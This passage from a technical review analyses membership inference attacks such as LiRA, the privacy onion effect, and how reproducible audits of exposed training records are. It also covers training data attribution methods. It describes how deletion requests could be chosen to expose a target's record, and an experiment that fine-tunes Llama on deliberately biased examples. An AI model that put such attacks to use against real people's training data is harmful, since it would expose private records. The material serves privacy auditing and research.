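- **Duplicates.** The effect was still there after they removed 5,275 duplicate pictures from the dataset.
- **Spare capacity.** Removing memorised pictures might leave the model more room to memorise others. To fill that room, Carlini and colleagues added 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-100 with random labels. The remaining CIFAR-10 pictures were still about as exposed.

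The last test suggests that it matters which outliers are in the data, not just how many. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for the pictures that protected a given target. For each other picture, they measured LiRA's accuracy on the target across the models trained without that picture. They then removed the 25 pictures whose absence helped the attack most. They report the attack's advantage, which here is 2 × accuracy − 1.

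| Ten target pictures | Advantage before | After removing 25 chosen pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Those that the original removal exposed most | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Chosen at random | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Initially safe | 0.02 | 0.14 |

For the targets in the first row, removing all 5,000 pictures had raised the advantage to 0.80. Removing 25 for each target produced more than half of that increase, so each target had been hidden mainly by a few related pictures. Carlini and colleagues had picked the ten targets because their risk rose so much, so they are extreme cases. The effect on random pictures was much smaller.

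These scores are all averages over random halves of the data, much like the results of the traditional game. The onion effect therefore shows that even a record's average risk depends on the pool the datasets are drawn from.

### Similar records and dataset size

Related records could produce the variation that Krčo and colleagues observed, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a pool of 15,000 records contains 15 that resemble a target record. A random dataset of 1,000 records from the pool will contain one of them on average. Suppose the target's AUC is 0.8 when the dataset contains no similar record, 0.55 when it contains one, and 0.5 when it contains more.

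| Similar records in the dataset | Probability | AUC for the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.8 |
| One | 38% | 0.55 |
| Two or more | 26% | 0.5 |

The AUC averages 0.63 and ranges from 0.5 to 0.8. This is very close to the pattern for the Adult record in 15 datasets, although similar records may not be the cause there.

The same example suggests why dataset size matters. A dataset of 10,000 records from this pool would contain about ten similar to the target, so the target would almost always be well hidden, with an AUC close to 0.5, and the two games would give similar results. A record with nothing similar in the pool could remain exposed at any dataset size.

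Krčo and colleagues measured the effect of dataset size using 20 Adult records, Synthpop, and datasets of 200 to 10,000 records. As the datasets grew, the average AUC and the typical gap between the two games both fell, though the gap was still not negligible at 10,000 records. They point out that a lower AUC naturally narrows the gap, since there is less risk left to vary.

The experimental design probably narrowed the gap further. In the 2024 version, the pool for the Adult experiments had about 15,000 records, so two random datasets of 10,000 share about two-thirds of their records, compared with about 7 per cent for datasets of 1,000. At the largest size, the traditional game therefore replaces only about a third of the dataset from one round to the next. Jälkö and colleagues found the same problem with shadow models trained on half of a pool. With a much larger pool, the gap at 10,000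 records might be wider.

### Nearest-neighbour models and SHAPr

Mesana and colleagues repeated the removal experiment on nearest-neighbour classifiers and report that it confirmed the onion effect. They removed the 10 per cent of training examples with the highest self-WaKA scores and ran LiRA again on the rest. At k = 1, the removed examples are the ones that a model most often gets wrong when trained without them. The table shows the AUCs for k = 1.

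| Dataset | All data | After removing 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.810 | 0.525 |
| Adult | 0.731 | 0.605 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.708 | 0.749 |
| IMDB | 0.610 | 0.666 |

These numbers are mixed evidence for the onion effect. The increases on CIFAR-10 and IMDB fit it and are stronger than the original result, where removal reduced the risk somewhat. On Bank, however, removal brought the attack close to guessing, which looks like a successful defence. The published tables don't show how well the attack did on the same 90 per cent of examples before the removal, which we would need to know to identify an onion effect there.

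The starting value for Bank is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study, in which LiRA's average success rate on Bank at k = 1 was 56 per cent, an advantage of 0.12. If no threshold gives a higher advantage than that, there is a limit on the AUC:

Highest possible AUC = 1 − (1 − advantage)² / 2 = 0.61

An AUC of 0.81 implies a success rate of at least 69 per cent at the best threshold. Either Mesana and colleagues measured LiRA's success rates at a threshold far from the best one, or the AUC and the success rates come from different kinds of measurement. So the removal may not explain all of the apparent drop on Bank.

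There is good reason to expect that removing a record will make some of the remaining records safer and others more exposed. In the earlier pool of four film reviews, B was exposed only because a model trained on A and D got it wrong. A is the only positive review, so without it every review in the pool is negative and B is safe. But if A had a second positive review right beside it, each would supply the correct label for the other, and removing one would expose the other.

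Mesana and colleagues found both kinds of change. They calculated how removing the 10 per cent would alter each remaining example's self-WaKA score, and compared this with the change in LiRA's success rate. The success rate tended to fall where the predicted change was negative and rise where it was clearly positive, and it hardly moved where the predicted change was near zero. This is better evidence than the overall AUCs that an example's risk depends on its neighbours.

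*SHAPr* provides weaker evidence about neural networks. Its deletion experiment tracked the scores of the remaining records, which fluctuated without a consistent trend. Shapley values can also rise after a deletion just because fewer records share the total. A proper replication would have to rerun a strong attack on each remaining record.

### Deletion requests

People who learn that they are highly exposed have the most reason to ask a company to delete their data, but Carlini and colleagues warn that, because of the onion effect, granting their requests could expose others. They also describe how someone could deliberately have certain records deleted to make a particular person's record easier to detect. In one of their examples, removing ten carefully chosen pictures from the training data raised LiRA's accuracy on a target picture from 66 to 81 per cent.

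Carlini and colleagues conclude that an audit applies only to the exact dataset the model was trained on. A hospital that retrains its model after deleting some patients' records would therefore need to play the model-seeded game again for the remaining patients. This takes a lot of computation because each record needs its own set of models trained without it. On the Adult data, with only 1,000 records and a fast generator, training the attack and playing both games took more than an hour of processor time per record.

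## Repeated training runs that flag different examples

A hospital that audits its model would like a list of the exposed patients so that it can protect or remove their records. The LiRA attack produces such a list by flagging every example whose likelihood ratio is above a threshold, but the list can change with the random seed. When Jebreel and colleagues repeated an audit of CIFAR-10 pictures 12 times with different seeds, two audits shared on average about 62 per cent of their flagged pictures, and the pictures flagged in all 12 made up only about a quarter of an average list. Lists can differ because the attack's measurements are noisy or because the trained models expose different examples. Most experiments do not separate these two causes.

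### LiRA on models that generalise well

Jebreel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in three ways. The baseline copied the original LiRA experiments. The second added standard measures against overfitting, such as rotating, recolouring and splicing together the training images, switching off random parts of the network during training, and penalising large weights more heavily. The third also used transfer learning, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet.

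They attacked each kind of model with LiRA and with a global threshold, which is a single cut-off for all pictures, as in the loss-threshold attack. The table shows the share of members that each attack caught when it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of non-members.

| Training | Test accuracy | LiRA | Global threshold | LiRA's AUC | Global threshold's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.6% | 10.3% | 0.10% | 0.76 | 0.60 |
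| With measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 0.11% | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| With transfer learning as well | 97.0% | 0.5% | 0.11% | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Random guessing would catch 0.1 per cent of members, so the global threshold did no better than chance here, even on the baseline, where its AUC was 0.60. On the same models, the offline version of LiRA had a lower AUC of 0.56 but caught 3.3 per cent of members.

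LiRA identified far fewer members of the better-trained models, which were also more accurate, in some cases only slightly. The third kind of model had a different architecture from the other two, but this explains little of the drop, because transfer learning with the original architecture still reduced LiRA's detection rate to 0.8 per cent.

These tests set the thresholds using the target's own members and non-members, which an outside attacker would not have. Jebreel and colleagues also took the thresholds from shadow models and assumed that one candidate in ten was a member. For the baseline model, 92 per cent of the examples LiRA then flagged as members were correct. That share fell to 73 per cent with the measures against overfitting and to 37 per cent with transfer learning, where most of the flagged examples were non-members.

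### Twelve audits of the same pictures

The repeated audits used the second kind of model. Each audit trained 256 models on random halves of the 50,000 training pictures, then used each model in turn as the target and the others as shadow models. Each picture was in the training data of 128 targets, and the audit listed it if LiRA detected it in at least one of them.

Jebreel and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists by their Jaccard similarity:

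Jaccard similarity = number of pictures on both lists / number of pictures on at least one list

When several lists are compared, the numerator is the number of pictures that appear on all of them. The average list lengths in the table are calculated from the published overlaps.

| | 0.001% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of one list | about 1,550 | about 6,350 |
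| Pictures shared by two lists | 954 | 4,239 |
| Jaccard similarity of two lists | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Pictures on all 12 lists | 367 | 2,748 |
| Pictures on at least one list | 4,833 | 18,132 |
| Jaccard similarity of all 12 lists | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The similarity across all 12 lists is low partly because it falls with each audit added. Another list can only shrink the set of pictures on every list and enlarge the set on at least one. Random lists of 1,550 pictures would overlap much less, since two of them would share about 48 pictures and no picture would be on all 12.

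Jebreel and colleagues also ran audits with altered training settings, including a different architecture and transfer learning. Across 16 audits, four of them altered, the similarity was 2.5 per cent, meaning that 2.5 per cent of the pictures flagged in at least one audit were flagged in all 16. They conclude from this that over 97 per cent of the pictures flagged in any single run were not consistently flagged in the others. But the 152 pictures flagged in all 16 audits would make up about a tenth of a single list of 1,550.

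The rule for getting onto a list also creates disagreement. Suppose that LiRA catches a picture in a share p of the models trained on it, and that this share never changes:

Chance of being on an audit's list = 1 − (1 − p)^128

If p is 1/128, the picture has a 63 per cent chance of being on each list but only a 0.4 per cent chance of being on all 12. If p is 5 per cent, it has a 98 per cent chance of being on all 12. Lists can therefore differ a great deal even if every picture's risk stays the same. The rule also includes pictures that aren't exposed at all. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, an attack that guessed at random would catch about 6,000 of the 50,000 pictures at least once in 128 tries, almost as many as LiRA did.

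LiRA's list was much better than a list of guesses. It included about 4,300 pictures that LiRA caught in five or more models, and guessing would almost never catch the same picture that often. When Jebreel and colleagues counted only these pictures, the similarity between two lists rose from 0.52 to 0.73, and the similarity across all 12 rose from 0.15 to 0.40. Much of the disagreement at this threshold therefore came from pictures that LiRA had caught in fewer than five models.

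The same change helped less at the stricter threshold, raising the similarity of two lists only from 0.50 to 0.56. Requiring that a picture be caught at least 64 times lowered the similarity to 0.38. If each picture had a fixed chance of detection, its count out of 128 would rarely differ from its average by more than about 11, so two lists of pictures caught at least 64 times should agree much better. Something shared by all the models in one audit must have differed between audits.

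The threshold is a likely cause. Each target has 25,000 non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.001 per cent allows no false alarms, and the highest-scoring non-member alone determines the threshold. Within one audit, the typical threshold was 27 per cent away from the median, and over all 12 audits it was 40 per cent away. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, which allows 25 false alarms, the figures were 7.5 and 12 per cent.

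### Rankings by likelihood ratio

Jebreel and colleagues got steadier results by ranking the pictures instead of applying a threshold. They scored each picture by taking the median log likelihood ratio among the 128 models trained with it and subtracting the median among the 128 trained without it. The rankings from two audits had an average correlation of 0.835.

The top of the ranking was less stable than the ranking as a whole. On average, two audits shared 330 of their top 500 pictures, and 134 pictures were in the top 500 in all 12 audits. Of the pictures in one audit's top 1 per cent but not another's, 70 per cent were still in the other audit's top 3 per cent, and 90 per cent were in its top 6 per cent.

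Ranking put about as many pictures on all 12 lists as the threshold did, but flagged fewer than half as many overall. With the threshold at 0.001 per cent, 367 pictures were on all 12 lists and 4,833 were on at least one. With the top 1,121 pictures from each ranking, 368 were on all 12 and 2,280 were on at least one. One reason may be that a ranking fixes the length of the list, so a stray non-member with a high score can't make one list much shorter than another.

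A picture's score was harder to reproduce than its rank. Only four pictures ranked first in the 12 audits. One of them ranked first three times, and its score averaged 45.8 over all 12 audits, but its median score was only 9.3 because a few very high scores pulled up the average.

Jebreel and colleagues conclude that LiRA is better for ranking examples than for selecting a small set of vulnerable ones from one run. That is reasonable, but their ranking score summarises 256 models, so it describes the learning algorithm, as the memorisation score does. Its stability doesn't show that the likelihood ratios from a single target model would rank the examples reliably.

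They also argue that vulnerability should not be viewed as an intrinsic property of examples. This is true of a picture's exposure in one model, but its average exposure can be very stable when the pool and the training procedure stay the same. In the privacy onion experiment, Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 classifiers in each of two runs and got almost exactly the same list of exposed pictures. An audit with 256 models gives a rougher estimate of the same kind of average.

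### Consistent lists and accurate lists

Other attacks have the same problem. Jebreel and colleagues report that Zhiqi Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six leading attacks, including LiRA, and found that the lists of examples flagged in repeated runs had a Jaccard similarity below 0.4 at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Only the loss-threshold attack was consistent.

The loss-threshold attack trains no shadow models and makes no random choices, so it always returns the same list for the same target. It would also tend to pick many of the same pictures on a retrained target, because easy pictures have a low loss in almost every model. This consistency is not evidence that the pictures were in the training set, since an attack that always flagged the first hundred files in alphabetical order would be perfectly consistent too. On CIFAR-10, the global threshold's lists were no better than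 guesses at this false positive rate.

An inconsistent attack can still be accurate. For example, an attack might flag a random half of the members on each run and never flag a non-member. Two runs would both flag a quarter of the members and together flag three-quarters, for a Jaccard similarity of one third. Combining their lists would find more members than either run alone, without adding false positives. Wang and colleagues proposed combining repeated runs in this way, though Jebreel and colleagues object to the amount of computation. Training 256 CIFAR-10 models took them about 29 hours, compared with seven minutes for one.

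Judging an attack's accuracy requires a measure of exposure that doesn't depend on the attacks themselves. Ye and colleagues define a model's true leakage about a record as how well an observer could distinguish the model from a new one trained on the same data without that record. By this definition, even an attack that always gives the same answer can miss an exposed record.

To find such oversights, Ye and colleagues looked for records that one attack identified and another missed. They compared two kinds of attack. One uses reference models (their term for shadow models) to judge each record separately, while the other trains no such models and takes less computation. On the records that only the stronger attacks could identify, the best attack had an AUC as high as 0.984, so the weaker attack had missed some of the most exposed records.

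Ye and colleagues also found that the most vulnerable records had higher average losses, and less spread in those losses, than other records. This fits the logic of LiRA, since training can lower the loss further on a hard record, and a small spread makes the drop easier to detect.

### Language models

Running LiRA on language models takes a lot of compute because it needs many shadow models, so earlier studies used weaker attacks or very small models. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models on C4, a large collection of web text. These models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, so even the largest is small by current standards.

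The first models were trained in a typical way, with one pass through the data and about 20 tokens of text per parameter. LiRA used 128 shadow models for each size. Its AUC was always below 0.7 and didn't rise or fall steadily with size. It was 0.592 for the model with 10 million parameters, 0.699 for 85 million, 0.547 for 489 million and 0.553 for the largest.

The attack worked much better when the models trained on the same text repeatedly. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. With a smaller dataset of about 500,000 texts, it was close to 1 after 13 passes. LiRA can therefore attack language models, and the low figures for typical training reflect how little trace most texts leave after one pass.

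Detecting that a text was in the training data also said little about whether the model could reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 of which were. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. The highest probability was 0.0067, and for most texts it was around 10⁻⁴⁴ or lower. Similarly, in the experiment by Meeus and colleagues with five versions of one answer, records with low self-influence were easier to extract than those with high self-influence.

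Longer texts and texts that came late in training tended to be more exposed. The greater exposure of late texts is consistent with the fading that Lesci and colleagues observed, so models that train on the same texts in a different order may expose different ones.

### One set of texts and 127 models

Hayes and colleagues measured how much individual verdicts depend on the seed by training 127 target models, each with 302 million parameters, on the same set of about 500,000 texts. They changed only the seed that controlled the order of the texts. They used the same 128 shadow models for every attack and gave each target its own threshold to keep the false positive rate the same.

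The overall results were very stable, with an average AUC of 0.752 and a standard deviation of 0.007. The verdicts on individual texts were not. If LiRA flags a text in a share θ of the targets, the chance that two targets give different verdicts is:

Flip rate = 2θ(1 − θ)

The flip rate is 0 when every target produces the same verdict and 0.5 when they split evenly. Hayes and colleagues called a text's verdict indistinguishable from a coin flip if a statistical test could not rule out an even split, which with 127 targets means that between 52 and 75 of them flagged the text.

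At a false positive rate of 2 per cent, about 18 per cent of members had coin-flip verdicts. About 40 per cent had a flip rate of at least 0.4, meaning that between roughly 28 and 72 per cent of the targets flagged them. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, about 15 per cent of LiRA's true positives were texts with coin-flip verdicts, and 42 per cent were texts with a flip rate of at least 0.4.

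Hayes and colleagues conclude that correctly flagging such a text as training data is a matter of luck, not evidence of reproducible inference. They are right about reproducibility, since retraining the model would reverse the result about half the time. But a flag is still evidence of membership. Suppose that LiRA flags a text in half of the models trained on it and in 2 per cent of those trained without it. A flag then multiplies the odds of membership by 25, while the absence of a flag only cuts them by about half.

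The second percentage can't be measured for any one text, because all 127 targets were trained on the same texts. But high values must be uncommon. Non-members were flagged by 2 per cent of the targets on average, so at most about 5 per cent of non-members could have been flagged by 52 or more of the 127. The members were chosen at random from the same pool, yet 18 per cent of them had coin-flip verdicts, so for most of those members, training on the text must have made a flag much more likely.

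The seed can also change how exposed the whole training set is. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* describes a test of this on a small language model fine-tuned on clinical notes.

*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) fine-tuned a model with three seeds, keeping the data, the settings and the attack's reference model the same. The paper's own attack had an AUC of 0.884 with the first seed and about 0.828 with the other two. A plain loss attack fell from 0.810 to about 0.741. The AUCs of all five attacks in the comparison dropped by 0.06 to 0.07, and their ranking stayed the same.

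This shared drop must mean that the first target was more exposed than the other two, because noise in the attacks can't explain it. The loss attack uses no other models, and the reference model never changed. The paper's main results came from the first target, so an audit of either of the others would have shown a lower risk from the same clinical notes.

### Telling the two causes apart

Whether an experiment can separate noise in the attack from differences between models depends on what it retrains.

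| Design | Target models | Shadow models | Source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve audits by Jebreel and colleagues | Retrained | Retrained | Both causes, mixed together |
| 127 targets by Hayes and colleagues | Retrained on the same data | Kept | The targets and their thresholds |
| One target, many sets of shadow models | Kept | Retrained | The attack |
| Several targets, each attacked with several sets of shadow models | Retrained on the same data | Retrained | Both causes, measured separately |

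Hayes and colleagues describe the third design but did not run it because it would require training too many models. To match their experiment, the design would need 127 sets of 128 shadow models, or 16,256 in total, whereas their experiment needed 255. They expect it would show similar instability.

A rough calculation suggests that the answer depends on the number of shadow models. In the earlier example of one record and two target models, the log likelihood ratio was 4 × (score − 4) and scores had a standard deviation of 1, so differences between targets give the ratio a standard deviation of 4. With 128 shadow models trained with the record and 128 without it, errors in the two estimated means would add a standard deviation of only about 0.25. With four of each, they would add about 1.4. Errors in the estimated spreads would add more, especially at strict thresholds, which depend on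 the far ends of the curves.

The fourth design would settle the question with a moderate amount of compute. It uses ten targets and ten sets of 128 shadow models, or 1,290 models in total. Scoring each target with each set gives 100 scores per example. Differences between the targets' average scores measure how much the trained models vary, and differences between the shadow sets' averages measure the noise in the attack. Comparing scores is also better than comparing verdicts, because a verdict can flip when the threshold moves even if the example's score stays the same.

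Even a real difference between two target models may not come from the example itself, because one model may have seen a similar text later in training than the other did. Checking this would require retraining each model with the same seed but without the example.

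## Training examples that change the spread of outcomes but not the average

A training example can change how much outcomes vary between training runs without changing their average. It can make all the models more alike, or push some runs one way and the rest the other way. Retraining with a new seed can also reverse an example's estimated effect, and researchers usually treat this variation as noise and average it away. To capture changes in the spread, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* to measure an example's effect on the whole distribution of outcomes over training runs.

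### A point with an average effect of zero

Suppose a model outputs a single number, and every model trained without a certain training point outputs 0. When the point is included, half of the seeds produce a model that outputs +2 and half produce one that outputs −2. The average output is 0 in both cases, so the point's expected leave-one-out effect is 0, even though including it changes the output by 2 in one direction or the other for every seed.

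Mlodozeniec and colleagues would give this point a high score. They define:

Distributional influence of z = difference between the distribution of outputs after training on D and the distribution after training on D without z

Both distributions are over seeds, with the rest of the data fixed. The difference between them can be a difference in means (the expected leave-one-out effect), a difference in variances, or a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. WaKA uses this kind of distance to compare distributions of losses. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use a version that takes the square root of the average squared distance moved. In the example, half of the mass at 0 must move up by 2 and half down by 2, so the distance is 2.

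Here the Wasserstein distance equals the change in each model, but in general it is only the smallest typical change that could turn one distribution into the other. The table compares three invented training points.

| Effect of the point | Outputs without it | Outputs with it | Mean effect | Wasserstein distance | Change in each model, same seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises every output | All 0 | All +2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
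| Splits the runs | All 0 | Half +2, half −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Reverses every run | Half +2, half −2 | Half −2, half +2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The training point that reverses the outcome of every run has the largest effect on each model, but the distribution of outcomes is the same with and without it, so no comparison of the two distributions could detect its effect.

The distribution of outcomes can reveal effects that an average hides. The earlier photographs P and Q both had a score of 0.5, but training on P leaves the standard deviation of the models' confidence at 0, whereas training on Q cuts it from 0.4 to 0.1. This change in spread shows that Q affects some seeds more than others, though it doesn't show which ones.

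### Examples found by their effect on the spread

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a real case in a small regression task. Removing the training point x30 changed the average prediction at a chosen input more than removing any other point. Removing x31 changed the average only modestly but made the retrained models' predictions vary much more, and x31 had the largest Wasserstein influence. Including x31 kept the predictions close together, which is the opposite of the splitting point's effect.

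They also searched MNIST for training examples whose removal would change the variance of a model's output a lot and its mean only a little. When they retrained without those examples, the distribution changed as predicted. Someone who wants repeatable training runs could use such a search to decide which examples to remove.

To see how much the choice of measure matters more generally, they made 20 random subsets of a training set, each missing a tenth of the data, and trained 50 models on each. They then ranked the subsets by each kind of influence and compared the top two subsets in each ranking.

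| Dataset | Overlap of mean and Wasserstein rankings | Overlap of mean and variance rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength measurements | 47% | 8% |
| MNIST | 54% | 11% |

Two random rankings would overlap by 10 per cent, so knowing which subsets most affected the mean did not help to find those that most affected the variance. Some of this disagreement may be noise. A variance estimated from 50 models has a standard error of about 20 per cent if the outputs are roughly normal, and removing a random tenth of the data may change the true variance by less than that. But the variance ranking was probably not all noise, because unrolled differentiation could partly predict it, though the other attribution methods that Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested could not.

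The standard test of attribution methods, the linear datamodeling score, still ignores the spread. It compares a method's predictions for many random subsets of the training data with the average output of models retrained on each subset. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) treats the variation between seeds as noise and shows how to correct for it with fewer retraining runs. In its experiments, the variance between seeds for a typical CIFAR-10 test picture was 3.43 times the variance between the subsets' average outputs. By the paper's formula, a method that predicted every average perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.48 with the outputs of single models.

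The ratio was much lower in two language tasks (0.19 and 0.39), which would allow correlations of 0.92 and 0.85. Every run in those tasks started from the same pretrained model, whereas the image classifiers started from random weights.

### What influence functions estimate

Influence functions estimate leave-one-out effects from the slope and curvature of the loss. The usual derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training finds it. A neural network's loss has many minima, so this derivation does not explain why the method often works on neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues derived the same formula from the training process, starting from unrolled differentiation.

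1. Give the example an adjustable weight in the training updates.
2. Before training starts, set the response to zero. The response is the rate at which the parameters would change if someone slightly reduced the example's weight.
3. At each training step, update the response along with the parameters. The curvature of the loss shrinks or enlarges the existing response, and the example's own gradient adds to it whenever the example is in the batch.
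4. At the end of training, use the response to estimate the parameters that the same run would have reached without the example.

With one parameter and the example in every batch, the update to the response is:

New response = (1 − learning rate × curvature) × old response + learning rate × example's gradient

Near a minimum, the curvature and gradient become nearly constant, and the response stops changing when it equals the gradient divided by the curvature. For example, if the gradient is 1 and the curvature is 2, the response tends to 0.5 wherever it started. This ratio is the influence function for one parameter. With many parameters, a matrix of curvatures called the Hessian replaces the single curvature.

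The argument holds at any local minimum, even if the loss is not convex. It requires smooth losses, a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace, and training that approaches the minimum fast enough. The example's gradient must also have no component along directions in which the loss is flat at the minimum. If training ends at a saddle point, the response can grow without limit.

Even when these conditions hold, the response may still include a component along the flat directions that influence functions leave out. In tests on the concrete data, this component made almost no difference, and late in training the two methods' predictions correlated at about 0.9.

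On this reading, an influence function shifts a trained model to approximately where a model trained without the example might have ended up, rather than from one unique best model to another. Applying the shift to many trained models estimates the whole distribution of models trained without the example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reached a similar result a second way, by assuming that trained parameters follow a Boltzmann distribution, which comes from physics and makes lower-loss parameters more likely. As that distribution concentrates on the lowest losses, the influence function's shift matches the distribution without the example at least as well as any other small shift.

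This reading also explains some apparent failures. Earlier work had found that influence functions could not predict the results of leave-one-out retraining. Unrolled differentiation seemed to fail in the same way on the concrete data, where the correlation between its predictions and the outputs of individual retrained models was near 0. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues averaged the outputs over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 0.9. The predicted shifts were mostly right but much smaller than the differences between seeds.

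An estimate of the shift based on local slope and curvature can still be far off when an example has a large effect. In the zero-mean example, suppose the model's output is its only parameter, θ. The rest of the data has a loss of θ²/2, which is lowest at 0, and the point has a loss of (θ² − 5)²/4. The total loss has minima at +2 and −2, and a random starting value determines which one a run reaches. At +2 the curvature is 8 and the point's gradient is −2, so the influence function estimates that removing the point shifts θ by −0.25, but the true shift is −2. At −2 the estimate is +0.25 and the true shift is +2.

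The predicted outputs after removal are therefore +1.75 and −1.75, but retraining without the point gives 0 every time. The estimated Wasserstein distance is 0.25 instead of 2. The formula works well for small changes. If the point keeps 90 per cent of its weight, the true outputs are about ±1.97, almost exactly as predicted. But when its weight falls to a fifth of the original, the two minima merge at 0, which a linear estimate doesn't capture. One example rarely has so much weight in a large dataset, but a group of examples might.

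### Influence as a hypothesis test

A change in spread can also expose an example to a membership attack. In the zero-mean example, an attacker could always tell whether the point was in the training set, because the output is 0 without it and +2 or −2 with it. Ye, Borovykh and colleagues found less extreme cases in *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (2023). They used Gaussian processes, which can stand in for neural networks and have output distributions that can be calculated exactly. Some added images, especially ones made of random pixels, hardly changed the average prediction but were easy to detect. Training on an image can make the prediction for it much less variable, and a difference in means doesn't measure that change. The average log likelihood ratio between the two distributions tracked the attack's success much better than the difference in means did.

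*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) uses this connection to define influence. An observer sees a number from a trained model, such as its loss on a test example, and has to decide whether the training data included a particular example. Let α be the chance of deciding that the example was absent when it was present, and β the chance of deciding that it was present when it was absent. The f-influence of the example is the curve that gives the lowest possible β for each α. This is the membership game for one example in one dataset, except that the observer can look at the model's behaviour on any example.

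They use a curve because an average can hide differences that affect which example to remove. Suppose that removing one harmful example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. The average gain is the same. Someone training a single model is guaranteed a gain only by removing the first example. Someone who will train ten models and keep the best would do better to remove the second, because there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one model will gain a full point.

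Curves can cross, so they don't always rank examples. Panda and colleagues therefore summarise each curve by the distance μ between two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 that are equally hard to tell apart:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If μ is 0, the observer can only guess. The earlier record, with mean log-odds of 6 in one case and 2 in the other, would have a μ of size 4. The sign of μ shows the direction of the influence. In the zero-mean example, the observer never errs, so μ would be infinite, but it would have no meaningful sign.

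Panda and colleagues justify the normal curves by proving that the combined influence of many small training steps approaches a normal distribution. However, their theorem about combining steps gives only an upper limit on the influence over a whole run, so it doesn't follow that the final models' outputs are normally distributed.

Estimating μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so the f-INE algorithm uses checkpoints from one run. At each checkpoint, it measures how closely the gradient for a test example matches the gradients of a random batch with the training example added, and those of a batch without it. It then treats the values from all the checkpoints as samples from the two distributions and reports the μ with the largest magnitude over all thresholds. It therefore measures the spread between different moments of one run, although the definition concerns different runs.

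### How the scores varied between runs

Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. They fine-tuned it on a set of instructions to which they had added 50 examples with answers biased against Joe Biden and 50 with answers biased against abortion. They compared f-INE with LESS, which averages the same kind of gradient similarity. Over three training runs, the top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained an average of more than 60 per cent of the Biden examples, compared with 44 per cent for LESS.

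The f-INE scores also varied less. For each training example, the researchers divided the standard deviation of its three scores by the absolute value of their mean. Averaged over the dataset, this ratio was 64 per cent lower for f-INE. The comparison may favour f-INE, because an average similarity is often close to 0, which makes the ratio very large. This happens less often with f-INE, because it always reports the most extreme value over many thresholds.

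One biased example, a short story about Biden's childhood, scored 2.64 under f-INE and 0.04 under LESS. The scales differ, but f-INE ranked the story in the top 10 per cent and LESS did not rank it highly. The average similarities with and without the story were close, but Panda and colleagues report that the distribution for batches without it had a long tail that the other lacked. They see this as an advantage of comparing whole distributions. However, some of the difference may have come from the other examples, since the story was only one of about 65 in the batches that included it.

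In a smaller experiment on MNIST that changed the order of two training images, existing methods gave one of the images a high score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later. The paper counts this as inconsistency. But the difference could be accurate if the image had a larger effect on one model than on the other. In that case, a score that stayed the same would be wrong about at least one of the models.

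### Which way one run went

Neither approach can show what an example did to one particular model. The splitting point has the same Wasserstein influence of 2 and the same infinite μ whether the model outputs +2 or −2. Mlodozeniec and colleagues say that a distributional method should aim to match the distribution of retrained models and "not the exact model". Unrolled differentiation follows one run at a time, but they judge it by the distribution it predicts. Panda and colleagues recommend other methods, such as in-run Data Shapley, for valuing the data in a specific run.

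An engineer may well need to know which training examples mattered in a specific run. In a reinforcement learning experiment, *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) trained a model three times with identical settings except for the seed, and the strength of the behaviour under study was 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. The attribution signal that worked also changed with the seed. The size of a response's gradient was informative in one run, its direction in another, and both in the third.

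Such training adds another source of variation, because the model helps produce its own later training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) notes that removing an example can change which data come next. The distribution of outcomes across seeds could show that an example sometimes strengthens a behaviour, but explaining the run that reached only 0.4 requires attribution with that run's seed fixed, as in *MAGIC* (2025).

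## Attribution for one training run with its random choices fixed

Researchers can find out how a training example affected a particular model by fixing every random choice in the training run and changing only the data. *MAGIC*, by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, very accurately predicts the effect of removing a small random part of the data. But the method needs a complete record of the training run, and most tests of it have removed groups of examples, so they are weak evidence that it would find a single memorised one.

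### TRAK and the average over models

Many earlier attribution methods deliberately averaged over models. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) designed *TRAK* to predict a model's output after training on any subset of the data by adding up the scores of the examples in that subset.

1. Replace a trained network with a straight-line approximation around its final parameters. The network then behaves like logistic regression, with each example's gradient as the input.
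2. Shorten the gradients, which can have millions of entries, by multiplying them by a random matrix. This roughly preserves how similar the examples are to each other.
3. Apply a standard formula for leave-one-out effects in logistic regression.
4. Repeat this for several models, each trained on a different random subset of the data, and average the results.
5. Shrink all the scores towards zero, so that the smallest become exactly zero.

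Park and colleagues included the fourth step because the training data cannot, by definition, explain differences between seeds. They retrained on random subsets instead of the full data because this handles duplicates better.

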